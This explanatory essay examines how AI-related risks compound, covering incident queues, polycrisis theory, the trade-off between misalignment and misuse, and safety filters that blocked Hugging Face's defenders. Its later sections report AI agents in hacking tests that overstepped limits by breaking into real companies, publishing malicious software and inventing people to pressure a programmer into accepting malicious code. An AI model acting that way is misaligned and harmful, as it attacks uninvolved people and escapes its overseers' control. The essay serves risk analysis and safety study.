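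That can be a sensible choice for each company and still cause many outages. A company that installs 100 rushed patches in a year, each with a 1% chance of breaking something, has a 63% chance of at least one failure. If 10,000 organisations install the same patch on the same day, something will break at about 100 of them at the same time.

But rushed patching doesn't explain most of the November outages. Microsoft's defect dates from July, three months before the PHP disclosure. The FAA's contractor was replacing old copper wire with fibre as part of a long modernisation programme. JPMorgan hasn't connected its bug with a patch, and Apple hasn't said what its update was for. The NSA's outage is the remaining case, but the link to PHP comes from Clayton, and the agency itself spoke only of routine maintenance.

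Senator Mark Warner therefore went beyond the evidence when he said that AI appeared to be playing a role in the outages. The failures at Microsoft, the FAA, Apple and the NSA all followed a change someone had made to a working system. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that AI will force people to make more such changes by finding flaws faster.

The number of attacks was also rising. The insurance broker Marsh said its clients had reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. The October figure covers the days just after the PHP disclosure, so it may reflect a short peak. It also doesn't measure how serious the incidents were.

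### How a small rise in incidents can overload a team

If incidents double, the people who respond to them may fall much more than twice as far behind. Suppose a team can close ten incidents a month on average. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for how long an incident stays open:

average time in months = 1 ÷ (incidents the team can close a month − incidents that arrive a month)

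| Arrivals a month | Average time to close one | Incidents open on average | Share open for more than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 months | 1 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 0.5 months | 4 | 14% |
| 9 | 1 month | 9 | 37% |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 | 61% |
| 10 or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Increasing arrivals by 19%, from 8 to 9.5 a month, quadruples the average delay. The team falls behind when several incidents arrive close together or one is unusually hard, and it catches up in quiet spells. A fifth of its time is free for catching up at eight arrivals a month, but only a twentieth is free at 9.5.

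Suppose the team works at an AI company, and its eight monthly incidents are three cases of misuse, three of models misbehaving and two complaints from foreign governments. If the monthly count in any one category rises by half an incident, the average delay rises from 0.5 to 0.67 months, which seems minor. If all three counts each rise by half an incident, the average delay rises to two months, which someone who looks at each category separately will miss.

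The formula assumes that incidents arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that the time needed to close each one follows an exponential distribution, with many quick cases and a few very long ones. It also assumes that the team handles incidents one at a time, in order of arrival, and never abandons one. If every incident took the same time to close, delays would be shorter but would still more than triple, from 0.3 months with eight arrivals to 1.05 months with 9.5.

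The figures are also long-run averages. A team whose load rises to 9.5 incidents a month can take years to fall two months behind. A sudden surge causes delays sooner. If ten extra incidents arrive at once, a team that normally gets eight a month clears them in about five months, because it reduces the backlog by two a month. A team that normally gets 9.5 needs about 20 months and could easily face another surge before then.

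Real incidents often aren't independent, which lengthens delays. If eight incidents a month arrive in groups of three, perhaps because one new flaw lets attackers into three systems, the average delay doubles from half a month to a month. In the earlier calculation of combined risk, bunching lowered the chance of at least one disaster in a year, but it only does harm when a response team has a fixed number of incidents to handle.

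Sorting incidents by importance helps a great deal. If two of the incidents each month are serious and the team always stops other work to handle them, it closes those two in about four days on average, however long the others wait. But somebody has to recognise which ones are serious, and an overloaded team has less time to check. In June, OpenAI's staff didn't understand what an alert meant, so they let a test continue after its agents had scanned the company's network.

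### Three hurricanes in 26 days

In a real case from 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to respond to three hurricanes in less than a month. Harvey hit Texas on 25 August, Irma reached Florida on 10 September, and Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September. In October, large wildfires broke out in California.

According to FEMA's after-action report (2018), the agency started the 2017 hurricane season with fewer staff than its target. By the time Maria arrived, it had sent most of the supplies in its Puerto Rico warehouse to islands that Irma had hit. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in *2017 Hurricanes and Wildfires* (2018) that 54% of deployed FEMA staff were working in roles for which the agency had not rated them as qualified at the peak of deployments in October. The office's *FEMA Disaster Workforce* (2020)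 found that 18 of FEMA's 23 specialist groups had a quarter or less of their staff available when Maria struck.

In the queue example, an overloaded team does the same work as before, only later. FEMA couldn't make Puerto Rico wait until it had finished in Texas, so it sent less prepared people. Overload can therefore lower the quality of a response as well as delay it, and a count of open incidents won't show the drop in quality.

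The hurricanes were connected because the same agency had to deal with all of them, not because one caused another. A cyberattack, an escaped model and a diplomatic crisis would be connected in the same way, even if they had nothing else in common. It is hard to say how much of the suffering in Puerto Rico came from the agency being overloaded. The island is far from the mainland and its power grid was already in poor condition, so Maria would have been a very difficult disaster even in a quiet year.

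### Kasirzadeh on risks that accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks that many smaller disruptions could add up to an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasts this "accumulative" hypothesis with the "decisive" one, in which a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or its prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes a series of lesser harms that interact and weaken society's ability to recover, until an event that a healthier society would have survived leads to an irreversible collapse.

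Her example is a future in which manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights all get worse together. Each makes some of the others harder to deal with. People who no longer trust official information, for instance, are less likely to follow instructions in an emergency. One of these problems alone might be tolerable for decades.

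The obvious objection to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that societies usually repair damage, so old harms don't pile up. In the queue example, the team eventually recovers from a bad month if incidents average eight a month, but at 11 its backlog grows by about one a month. The hypothesis therefore holds only if AI causes harm faster than people can repair it, or damages the repairers themselves. Her paper shows that this is possible but doesn't estimate the rate of harm or the rate of repair.

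Repair was faster in November. Microsoft restored its email in about a day, and the FAA lifted its ground stop the same evening. Neither outage is known to have made the others worse. But restoring a service is only part of recovery. Nearly three weeks after the ground stop, Duffy and Bedford still gave Congress different accounts of what had gone wrong. Mistrust may also outlast the outages. Conspiracy theories spread online, and some people in the United States and Britain panic-bought generators and emergency supplies.

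### How crises become entangled

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general theory of how crises in different systems combine. It distinguishes slow stresses, which weaken a system over years, from fast triggers, which push it out of balance. In the FAA's case, the ageing network would be the stress and the new router the trigger. According to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*, Senator Maria Cantwell was puzzled that 68 earlier installations had caused no trouble. The theory explains this only if something about the 69th was different, such as the faulty fibre line.

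Lawrence and colleagues describe three ways in which crises can become linked:

- Several systems may suffer from a common stress, as when many organisations all depend on old software.
- A crisis in one system may set off a crisis in another. Microsoft's outage disrupted email and online reporting at some British police forces, though that was a small effect.
- Two systems may make each other worse in a loop.

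A feedback loop would be the most dangerous of these for AI risk. Suppose attackers exploit a flaw, and companies rush out a patch that breaks some of their systems. Their engineers spend the following week fixing those systems and install the next patch late, which lets in more attackers. Nobody has shown that this happened in November.

Lawrence and colleagues call crises entangled when they do more harm together than they would have done separately. The November outages probably don't meet that standard. An airline passenger who also couldn't read her email was worse off, but there is no evidence that the five failures did much more harm together than they would have done separately.

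In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI could bring far more challenges at once. They argue that AI systems able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. New weapons, new means of seizing power and questions about the moral status of digital minds might then arrive within a few years of one another. They illustrate the speed by noting that if the last hundred years had been compressed into ten, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

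People would not think ten times as fast, and elections and treaty negotiations would probably take about as long as before. An institution that could handle two major challenges a year and normally faced one would now face ten. This argument depends heavily on how much progress speeds up. If AI speeds up laboratory research but building factories, running clinical trials and passing laws still take years, many of the challenges will be spread over a longer period.

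### Crises can also build capacity

A crisis often leaves people better prepared. After the ground stop, the FAA switched off the function that had caused the flood on more than 60 other routers and stopped installing new ones. In 2017 FEMA increased its capacity during the disasters by borrowing staff from across the federal government. Daniel expects the surge of old flaws to subside, because developers will use AI to check new software before releasing it. Jake Williams, a security consultant, says of flaws like those in PHP that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit".

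AI can also speed up the response. It helped test the PHP fixes, and Cloudflare had protected its customers about nine hours before the flaws became public. Under the queue formula, even modest help greatly shortens delays when a team is close to its limit. If AI lets the team close 12 incidents a month instead of ten, and 9.5 still arrive, the average delay drops from two months to 0.4 months.

If AI doubles both the arrivals and the closures, to 19 and 20 a month, the average delay halves to one month. But the defenders also have less time. If attackers used to need two months to exploit a flaw and now need two days, far more systems are exposed than before, despite the shorter delay.

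AI also can't speed up every part of a response. During Microsoft's outage, restoring each server took five steps, including two restarts, and engineers had to bring servers back in groups so that waiting traffic wouldn't overwhelm them again. The outage also broke the connections that OpenAI's and Anthropic's products use to read customers' email and calendars. An organisation that relies on AI agents to coordinate its emergency response could lose those agents during the emergency.

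Learning from a crisis also takes time, and another may come first. FEMA's reports on the 2017 hurricane season came out the following summer. After the ground stop, Duffy nearly doubled his request for money to modernise air traffic control, to about $50 billion, but several lawmakers said Congress might not approve all of it. Hiring and training also take experienced people away from responding to incidents.

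An AI company can also slow down. In the queue example, the overloaded team, with 9.5 incidents arriving a month, could get its delay back to half a month by raising its capacity from 10 incidents a month to 11.5. The company could get the same delay by releasing or testing new models slowly enough that only eight incidents arrive a month.

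## Safeguards that reduce one risk and increase another

In the worked calculation, the imaginary AI company could remove one risk and leave the other two unchanged. Real safeguards sometimes reduce one risk and increase another. A model that obeys more reliably may be more useful to a criminal, and a filter that blocks attackers may also block the people defending against them. A company in this position can't find its lowest possible total risk by adding up the lowest level it could reach for each risk alone.

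### Obedient models and malicious users

Alignment itself may be one of these safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, ask what would follow if alignment research succeeded. They are the philosophers who made the many risks argument against racing to AGI. Here they consider future AI systems that are much better than people at every kind of intellectual work and powerful enough to dominate humanity. They argue in four steps:

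1. A misaligned system of this kind would probably seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. People could permanently lose control.
2. An aligned system would try to do what its operators want, even if they want to dominate everyone else.
3. Operators can carry out a long and complicated plan only with a system that reliably follows instructions. A dictator can't run a country through an AI system that ignores him.
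4. Alignment therefore makes a takeover by the system less likely and catastrophic misuse more likely.

Some critics doubt the first step, that a misaligned AI system would seek extreme power. They argue that seeking it has downsides and that there may be more direct ways to reach a goal. The system might also follow many separate habits instead of pursuing one goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that taking power would be easy for a vastly superior system, and that training could also produce habits of seeking power. But they accept that some misaligned systems might be less dangerous than the argument suggests.

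The second step depends on whose wishes the system follows. A system aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally would not help one group dominate another. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to take over but too unreliable for a dictator's plans. A half-aligned system could also help someone carry out a single terrible attack and still be likely to seize power later.

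A system with fixed goals is harder to redirect towards something terrible, but it becomes misaligned as soon as its operators want something else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that whether the trade-off exists depends on the methods developers use, not on the meaning of "alignment".

### Which alignment methods have this problem

They think the trade-off is plausible for several leading methods. The most common is training on feedback, in which people or another model rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like those rated highly. Developers usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training it to be harmless helps prevent misuse. But a model that gives useless or false instructions for making a weapon isn't much of a threat even if it never refuses, so training it to be helpful and honest may create most of the danger. A small amount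 of further training can also remove the refusals while leaving the model helpful.

Another method, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest, but it can also make the model less honest. It requires access to the model's internals, so the people most able to misuse it are the developers and anyone who has stolen the weights.

Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, which means that people can correct their goals. But whoever gains control of a corrigible system can also change its goals to suit their own.

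Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about research on robustness and AI control. Robustness research is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable under strange or hostile requests, which would make jailbreaks harder. Control research is meant to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned, for example by monitoring it. Neither gives people much new power to steer a model, although a perfectly robust model would also keep any bad goals its developers had chosen.

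They call their case speculative and don't think it is a reason to give up on alignment. The trade-off is probably weaker during the safe period than their argument suggests, because they compare a system that obeys with one that nobody can direct. A model that can help alignment researchers already follows instructions well enough to help a criminal, so making it somewhat more reliable may add little to the risk of misuse.

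Misuse and misalignment can rise together. In the experiments with insecure code, training a model to harm its users made it misaligned in other ways.

### Measures that might lower both risks

Social measures may avoid the trade-off more often than technical ones. A race makes developers careless about every danger, so slowing it down should reduce both misuse and misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that outside assessments before release, clear liability for harm, mandatory safety cases and identity checks on customers would probably reduce both too. Even if one of these measures greatly reduced misuse, there would be no obvious reason to expect more misalignment.

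Some social measures can also reduce one risk while increasing another. If a government pays for more alignment research, the money may go to methods that have this trade-off. Publishing a model's weights helps independent safety researchers and keeps a few companies from holding all the power, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse the model. Social measures would also do little once a misaligned system able to take over had escaped, because by assumption nobody could stop it.

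### The filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigators

According to Hugging Face, analysing the July 2026 attack meant submitting large amounts of real attack material to AI models. The misuse filters of commercial models blocked the investigators' requests, so they ran the freely available Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. With it, they did work in hours that would usually take days, and they did not send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

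OpenAI had switched off such filters in the attacking agents for its test, so filters meant to stop attackers hindered only the victim.

Some people drew strong conclusions from this. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, as saying that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told her that defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine an attack in progress. His business depends on open models, and he has opposed restrictions on them before. His company's own report was more cautious and called its experience "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

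The episode is good evidence that filters can obstruct defenders, but it doesn't show how many attackers the same filters stop. Hugging Face also finished its analysis, so the filters probably only delayed it.

A filter that only reads requests can't fully solve this problem, because an investigator and an attacker may submit the same file and differ only in who they are and what they will do with the answer. A developer could check users' identities and intended uses in advance and give approved defenders a version with fewer filters. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI gave Hugging Face this kind of access after the breach.

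Vetted access would remove much of the conflict, but only for organisations that obtain it before an attack. A small company that has never thought about AI-run attacks would still be locked out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face stole several of its credentials. An attacker who did the same to an approved defender might also gain access to an unfiltered model, so the developer would need to keep monitoring approved accounts. The defender would also have to send sensitive evidence to another company, which Hugging Face was glad to avoid.

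A downloaded model has none of these drawbacks, but attackers can download it too. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models at the time. A ban might have kept such models from some future attackers, though not from those who already had copies. But it would have made it harder for law-abiding companies to do what Hugging Face did.

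### Hacking tests that reached real targets

Testers have to let a model hack to find out how much it would help a criminal hacker. They often switch off its misuse filters as well, to see what it can do without them. If the test isn't properly sealed off, an attempt to measure misuse risk can cause a misalignment incident.

The Hugging Face breach was one example, and it led Anthropic to search records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models were working in test environments built by Irregular, an Israeli contractor. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access on. The models still had their safety training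 but ran without the usual filters and monitoring.

The same fault affected other developers. On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had broken into an outside service during a test by Irregular. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. OpenAI also had an incident of this kind, separate from the attack on Hugging Face (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May. Google told the companies but did not announce it publicly because it thought the model had done no damage, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

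In its *Incident Report* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a separate incident of its own. In ten of 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Here the open internet connection and the disabled filters were both deliberate.

| Test | Internet access | What the model did | Did it stop when the target turned out to be real? |
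|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Unintended | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Unintended | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company | No; it suspected the truth but decided it was in a simulation |
| Anthropic, research model | Unintended | Broke into one company's application | Yes |
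| OpenAI | Unintended | Broke into a real website with the same name as its fictional target | It took the site for part of the test |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Unintended | Broke into an outside service | Not reported |
| Google, Gemini | Unintended | Entered three companies' systems | Yes, according to Google |
| AISI, mostly Claude Mythos 5 | Deliberate | Tried to put malicious code into a public software project and to deceive people | Unclear when it knew |

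A mistake by one contractor, Irregular, affected tests for four competing developers, which makes it a real example of a common cause. The developers report up to eight victims between them, but some may be counted more than once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a made-up target that shared its name with a real company, and it could be the same company.

In AISI's worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. The programmer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

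Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These figures don't give a reliable failure rate. Some agents reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left for them, so the runs weren't independent. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the agents think they couldn't finish the task by permitted means, but agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had what they needed.

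Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. They were trying to finish the task they had been given, and most were wrong about what was real. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls AISI's case "genie behavior", presumably after the genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. This complicates the trade-off between misalignment and misuse, because training for persistence may increase both. A very persistent agent is more useful to a criminal and more likely to break rules to finish an innocent task.

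### Can tests be made safe?

Most of these incidents were avoidable. In the Irregular cases, somebody could have checked for an internet connection before the tests began and watched the runs as they happened. Anthropic also thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if their instructions had clearly specified which systems they could attack.

AISI had opened the connection so its agents could download tools, which doesn't require access to the whole internet. It already used finer network controls in all its other tests and now plans to use them in hacking tests too. It admits it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and was too slow to reconsider.

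Testers can also keep some safeguards while measuring a model's full ability. A monitor could let an agent attack anything inside the test and stop it as soon as it approaches an outside system. AISI is building live monitoring that can block such actions.

But part of the conflict is harder to remove. A hacking test has to contain the same ability it measures, and the models most worth testing are the most likely to escape. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a previously unknown flaw. A sealed test also can't show everything a model might do. AISI saw a model try to manipulate real people during a test for the first time, and it might not have discovered this behavior if the people had been simulated.

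These cases also weaken the claim that outside assessments lower every risk. Irregular and AISI are the kind of outside testers that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend, but Irregular's tests led to real break-ins, and during AISI's test, agents tried and failed to attack real people. Without outside testers, however, developers would know less about their models and the public would have to trust the developers. Holding testers to the same security standards as developers is a better remedy than doing without them.

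Liability could have mixed effects too. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* reports that lawyers disagree about whether developers could face prosecution for such break-ins. The main American law against hacking refers to people who act knowingly or intentionally, and the companies didn't tell their agents to attack anyone outside the test. Clearer liability would give developers a reason to seal their tests, but it could also discourage them from looking for past failures. Anthropic found its three incidents by looking for them, and the two victims it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

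### What a limit on total risk should count

Suppose a company can set its misuse filter to one of three levels. For each level, the table gives invented probabilities of a catastrophe within a year, first from attacks that use the company's model and then from attacks that defenders could have stopped with the model's help.

| Filter | Attackers use the model | Defenders can't use the model | Total |
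|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Medium | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Strict | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

One team reports that it can reduce the first risk to 0.2%, and another that it can reduce the second to 0.1%. Both are right, but no single filter setting achieves both figures, so the lowest total the company can reach with one setting is 0.5%, not 0.3%. If its limit is 0.4%, it has to stop or find a better design. With vetted access, it could use the strict filter for strangers and the loose one for approved defenders, which might bring the total close to 0.3%.

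When reducing one risk increases another, setting a separate limit for each can lead a company to choose the more dangerous option. Suppose a company limits each risk to 1%, and its model has a 0.9% risk of misalignment and a 0.9% risk of misuse. A new training method would change these to 0.3% and 1.1%. The total would fall from about 1.8% to 1.4%, but the company would have to reject the method because the misuse risk would exceed its limit.

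The reverse can happen too. If a model has a 1.1% risk of misalignment and a 0.4% risk of misuse, a change that brings both to 0.9% would let it pass, even though the total rises from about 1.5% to 1.8%. A limit on the total would rank the options correctly in both cases. To use it, the company would have to re-estimate every danger whenever it changed a safeguard, including dangers the safeguard isn't designed to affect.

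The total also has to cover a long enough period. A company close to its limit could lower this month's risk by cancelling its hacking tests, but it would then know less about the model before releasing it. Suppose a test has a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 20% chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise add 0.5 percentage points to the risk after release. If the company can fix the flaw, the test removes 0.1 percentage points of risk on average, twice what it adds. A limit that covered only the testing period would include the risk added by the test but not the larger reduction after release.

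A company may overlook some of the people harmed. The company frameworks set thresholds for what a model might do or help someone do, but none covers attacks that succeed because a filter blocked a defender's request. If a company leaves the column for these attacks out of the table, the strict filter looks best, with a risk of 0.2%, although it is no safer overall than the loose one.
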